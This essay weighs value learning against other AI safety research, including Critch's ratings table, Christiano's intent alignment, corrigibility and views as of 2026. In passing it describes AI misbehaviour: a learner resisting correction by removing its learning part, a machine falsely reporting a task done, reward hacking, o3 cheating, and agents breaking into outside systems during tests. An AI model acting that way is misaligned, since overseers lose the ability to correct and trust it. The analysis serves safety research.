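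If nobody can write the goal by hand, the machine has to learn it, much as programs learn to recognise cats that nobody can define. Soares lists several unsolved problems with this approach. Programmers who label examples by how much diamond they contain might define diamond by the arrangement of carbon atoms. If the machine then adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, its model may no longer contain anything that matches the labels. The machine also has to identify what its examples leave out and ask about it. It might spend two weeks asking whether people care about wind patterns and differences in elevation before asking whether a happy-looking figure needs a brain.

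Soares concludes that other precautions exist to prevent disaster, while "it is value learning which could enable success". His conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that human values are fragile, so that leaving out a single element could destroy most of what people care about. Soares doesn't try to establish this in the paper. The second is that advanced AI will search very hard for whatever scores best on a fixed goal. Rohin Shah doubted this in 2020, when he described systems trained by reinforcement learning as a grab bag of heuristics that happen to earn reward. If Shah is right about future systems too, an AI whose goal omits something is less likely to push everything else to an extreme. Progress since 2015 has also made part of the problem easier, because a language model could probably predict that people care more about brains than wind.

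In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) recommend value learning as one of many research priorities. Their list grew out of a 2015 conference and accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. They divide technical work on reliable AI into four areas: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure the specification is the right one, protecting the system from attack, and keeping people in control of it. They place inverse reinforcement learning in the second area, as a long-term project. They argue that people may be unable to write down their preferences for a system that acts across many domains. They add that even turning a body of law into a utility function was far beyond anyone's ability at the time, and that the result would be unsatisfactory because legislators expect the people who apply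 the law to use judgement and to share their background values.

Proponents justify spending on value learning research by comparing it to home insurance. If a £300,000 house has a 0.2% chance of burning down each year, the expected annual loss is £600, so a premium of a few hundred pounds is reasonable even though a fire is unlikely. They also warn against confident predictions that a technology will never arrive. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

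The insurance argument supports a modest investment in the whole list. It gives no reason to put value learning ahead of the other items, and Russell and colleagues don't rank them. It also doesn't show whether the field already has enough people.

*New year, new research agenda post* goes further, recommending as a first choice that researchers understand what people want from superintelligent AI well enough to write down a principled way of modelling them, including their preferences about how they are modelled. Developers could then avoid an "alignment tax", the extra work that slows down safe systems and gives unsafe ones an advantage. The post calls the problem "more tractable than many people think". According to Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, however, it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. The two essays disagree mainly about tractability,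 and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the more doubtful view, because it implies that success depends on finding the right assumptions about people.

### A shared score for ordinary researchers

A quantitative benchmark could make the field more tractable even before any of these puzzles are solved. Supporters argue that a shared test, such as the proposed contest to learn goals from beginners' video games, would draw in ordinary machine-learning researchers, who could compete on a score without accepting any theory about superintelligence. If one person's benchmark led 50 others to spend a tenth of their time on the problem, it would add the equivalent of five full-time researchers.

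A benchmark with a hidden score is also attractive because it can measure what happens when a program pursues a learned goal too hard. Suppose a learner's reward function is roughly right, and its real score in the alien-shooting game rises from 100 to 1,200 in a day of practice. After a week, the learned reward is still rising, but the real score has fallen by 700 points to 500 because the learner has found a way to earn the reward without hitting any aliens. Researchers could compare this loss between methods, or between a weak learner and a strong one given the same learned reward. If Soares is right, the strong learner will often lose more, so the results would provide evidence about a claim that is otherwise hard to test.

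Competitors may raise their scores without learning much about values, though. The team that won the first BASALT contest hand-coded much of its agent's building behaviour, and agents trained on a constant reward do well in many tests with programmed experts. The case for a benchmark therefore depends on whether methods that win in a game also work on tasks with no hidden score to check against. No experiment has settled that, but a good benchmark would cost little compared with training a leading model, so it seems worth trying even if the chance of success is fairly low.

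### Critch's ratings

Attracting more researchers is useful only if their work reduces the danger. In 2020, Andrew Critch scored ten areas of research out of ten on how much contributions to them would help existential safety, his term for preventing risks from AI at least as bad as human extinction. He also scored how much a researcher concerned about such risks would learn from each area, and its neglect, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought was needed. He describes all the scores as entirely subjective.

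| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (understanding how trained models work) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
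| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Preference learning, Critch's term for learning what people want in a form that can guide a machine, shares the lowest helpfulness score. He expects companies to use it mostly to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use and advertisements they want to click on. The advertising industry has always needed such models, so he thinks the subject is unlikely to be neglected. He also thinks progress would do some harm, because companies would release powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to negotiate international treaties on their use.

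Whether faster progress does harm depends on how companies time their releases. Suppose a company releases an assistant as soon as it handles 99% of requests acceptably. Better preference learning then brings the release forward and leaves the failure rate at 1%. If the company instead releases on a fixed date to keep up with its rivals, the same research might raise the figure to 99.5% and halve the failures. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the first pattern, since the company held the model back until a later version could meet its standards. A company under more competitive pressure might act more like the one with a fixed release date.

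Critch's other reason is that alignment research usually concerns one person and one machine, while he expects the most difficult risks to come from many people and many machines interacting. He gives the example of a million operations, such as a person delegating a task or a company putting a system to a new use. To be even 55% sure that none of them leads to catastrophe, one would need to be 99.99994% sure of each, because 0.9999994 to the power of a million is about 0.55. A small chance of failure therefore matters a great deal when systems are used this widely. The example is weaker as an argument against preference learning, since better estimates of what people want are one way to make each operation safer.

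The boundaries between his categories also affect the ratings. One reader objected that fairness and computational social choice, which he rates at 6 and 7, both need information about individuals' preferences before anyone can combine or compare them. He gives human-robot interaction a 6, largely because it makes researchers think about real people, but much of the work on learning from demonstrations is also done in that field. Very similar research could therefore get a 1 or a 6, depending on its category.

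Critch's view of neglect has held up well for narrow value learning. Companies now train reward models routinely and have an obvious reason to learn whether a customer wants a short answer. They have much less reason to learn what the customer would want after years of reflection, or how to weigh the customer's wishes against those of people who never use the product. His recommendation follows if commercial research will cover the work that matters for safety, or if most of the remaining work would mainly speed up deployment. Someone who thinks ambitious value learning is necessary and that companies won't pay for it could accept all his remarks about advertising and still choose to work on it.

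### Trying to do what the user wants

Others doubt that AI developers need an ambitious account of human values. Paul Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its user wants. His 2018 essay, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, distinguishes getting a machine to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is. An assistant who buys apples because they mistakenly think their employer wants them is still aligned in this sense. Christiano considers such mistakes less urgent and expects that reducing them will require quite different techniques.

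Value learning is still necessary under this definition, since an assistant can't try to do what someone wants without some idea of what that is. But the definition moves much of the work of finding this out from the developers to the machine. An aligned assistant has a reason to ask about the apples, notice its employer's disappointment and improve its understanding, so its developers can start with an incomplete account of what the employer wants. A machine that had a perfect account but no wish to follow it would not do these things.

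In an interview with AI Impacts, Adam Gleave said that getting information about what people want was one of the technical problems researchers need to solve before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shah broadly agreed with Gleave's case for safety work but was less worried about this problem and more concerned with how to create a system that tries to do what its user wants. Since 2020, the evidence on language models has mostly supported Shah's order of priorities. For example, OpenAI's o3 cheated even though it could say that users didn't want it to.

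Even so, it can be hard to tell a mistaken assistant from a misaligned one. Suppose a machine uses a fixed formula for its owner's wishes that works well for years and then causes a disaster in a situation the formula doesn't cover. One could say it was trying to help and made an error, or that it was only ever following the formula. The owner suffers the same loss either way. Christiano's advice is therefore best if machines or people usually discover the mistakes before the harm becomes irreversible.

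Christiano and Shah were both fairly optimistic about AI risk. Christiano estimated that it lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could reduce this loss to 5% because so few people were working on the problem. Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. He expected progress to be gradual enough for researchers to see problems early and fix them. He put the chance of disaster at 70% if AI suddenly became vastly more capable, but he was much less confident in that figure.

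### Correction and oversight

If the safety of an imperfect machine depends on people correcting it, preserving their ability to do so may deserve more effort than improving its first guess about their values. In an agenda covering eight research areas, Taylor (2016) similarly distinguishes research that aims to specify goals better from research that aims to make systems safe even when their goals are slightly wrong.

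Researchers call a machine corrigible if it doesn't resist being corrected or switched off. Soares explains why a machine that learns values won't automatically have this property. Suppose the machine gives mechanical dolls a high rating, and predicts that further training would lower the rating and lead to a future with fewer dolls. If it chooses actions by its current ratings, it has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns. Value learning therefore can't replace work on corrigibility, because the machine has to let its training continue.

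Corrigibility is attractive mainly because a machine that accepts correction can start out quite bad. If each round of correction removes half of its remaining errors, about 3% of them are left after five rounds. A machine that starts with a tenth as many errors but blocks all correction stays at 10% of the first machine's original number. Corrigibility is also a narrower goal than human values, although researchers have found that some simple formal requirements for it conflict with maximising expected utility.

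Correction works only if somebody notices the error. Soares gives the example of an operator who asks a machine to hide a friend from danger. The machine could abandon the friend, use the resources this saved to improve the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. The operator would then have no reason to correct it. A machine that learned only from the operator's reactions to what they observed might conclude that the operator preferred this outcome.

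Oversight research looks for ways to catch such deception. One approach is to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of this kind had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. If he is right, oversight is both tractable and neglected, which makes a strong case for working on it before value learning.

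Corrigibility and oversight don't settle every question about values. Soares warns that a controllable superintelligence could give a very small group control of the future. If a machine accepts every correction from its owners, how good it is for everyone else depends on how good the owners are. Someone still has to decide whose wishes count, though that may be more a task for governments and the public than for computer scientists.

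### Opinion in 2026

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left the field because he thought current methods would be enough. Transformer reports that, besides claiming that language models understand people, he argues that developers can fail at alignment many times, survive and learn from each failure. New models are very expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly, so he doesn't expect any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment.

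More research can still be a good use of someone's time after a large fall in the estimated risk. A 5% chance of extinction corresponds to an expected loss of 400 million lives in a world of 8 billion people, so research that removed a hundredth of that risk would save four million lives in expectation. Garriga-Alonso's decision makes sense if extra work would hardly change the risk, which is a claim about tractability.

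Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, disagrees with him about what happens next. He says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods work on it. Greenblatt expects many of these methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. All three could accept that today's models are easier to align than people feared and still recommend more research.

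Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to the level society accepts from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt also stresses political will, writing that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%, and that the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. On Russell's view, an extra person might do more good by working on regulation than by improving methods that companies have too little reason to use.

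The incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, are evidence for both sides. They fit Garriga-Alonso's prediction that developers would have failures they could survive and learn from. But the methods in use didn't prevent them, and a more capable system might have done irreversible damage. Leike, Greenblatt and Russell focus on oversight and regulation in their answers, and none of them calls for better ways of inferring values from behaviour. So even people who want much more safety research may not want more value learning research.

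The timing of the work matters too. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, quotes Gleave as expecting hundreds of times more people to work on safety as powerful AI got closer, so he saw most value in laying foundations that those people could use. The economist Robin Hanson thought that about a hundred people should pay attention to the problem and that the rest of the effort should wait for a concrete design. His argument for waiting is weaker now that researchers can experiment on capable systems, but the larger workforce makes each additional person less important. Bergal also identified a disagreement, still relevant today, over whether developers who find a fault will correct its cause or patch it and carry on.

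### Automating the research

AI systems may also take over part of the work. In 2020, Shah suggested that people align machines up to about ten times as intelligent as themselves, then delegate the alignment of much stronger ones to those machines. Some researchers argue that a machine that learns values would have an incentive to help, because it can't satisfy people's preferences without understanding them. If so, human researchers only need to get value learning roughly right before machines can improve on it. The plan fails if the first machines are good at research but pursue different goals from their developers.

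Automation would reduce the need for people most quickly where a program can score the results. On a video-game benchmark with a hidden true score, for example, an AI system could propose a learning method, run it, read the score and try again thousands of times, so one more human competitor would add very little.

But a faster search also makes flaws in the score more dangerous, just as a planner that compares more plans is more likely to pick a badly misrated one. An automated system that tries 2,000 ideas is far more likely than a human team that tries 20 to find a trick that gets an excellent score without learning the players' goal. Somebody has to design tests that expose these tricks and check the winning method in situations the benchmark leaves out.

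People would also still have to make choices that no score can settle, such as whether to treat a habit as a weakness or as something the person wants, and whose preferences a system should serve. An extra person with those skills could be more valuable after automation than before it, while someone who would only tune algorithms might do better in another field. How large this shift should be depends on how well people can judge machine-produced research, particularly when a wrong answer looks as convincing as a right one.
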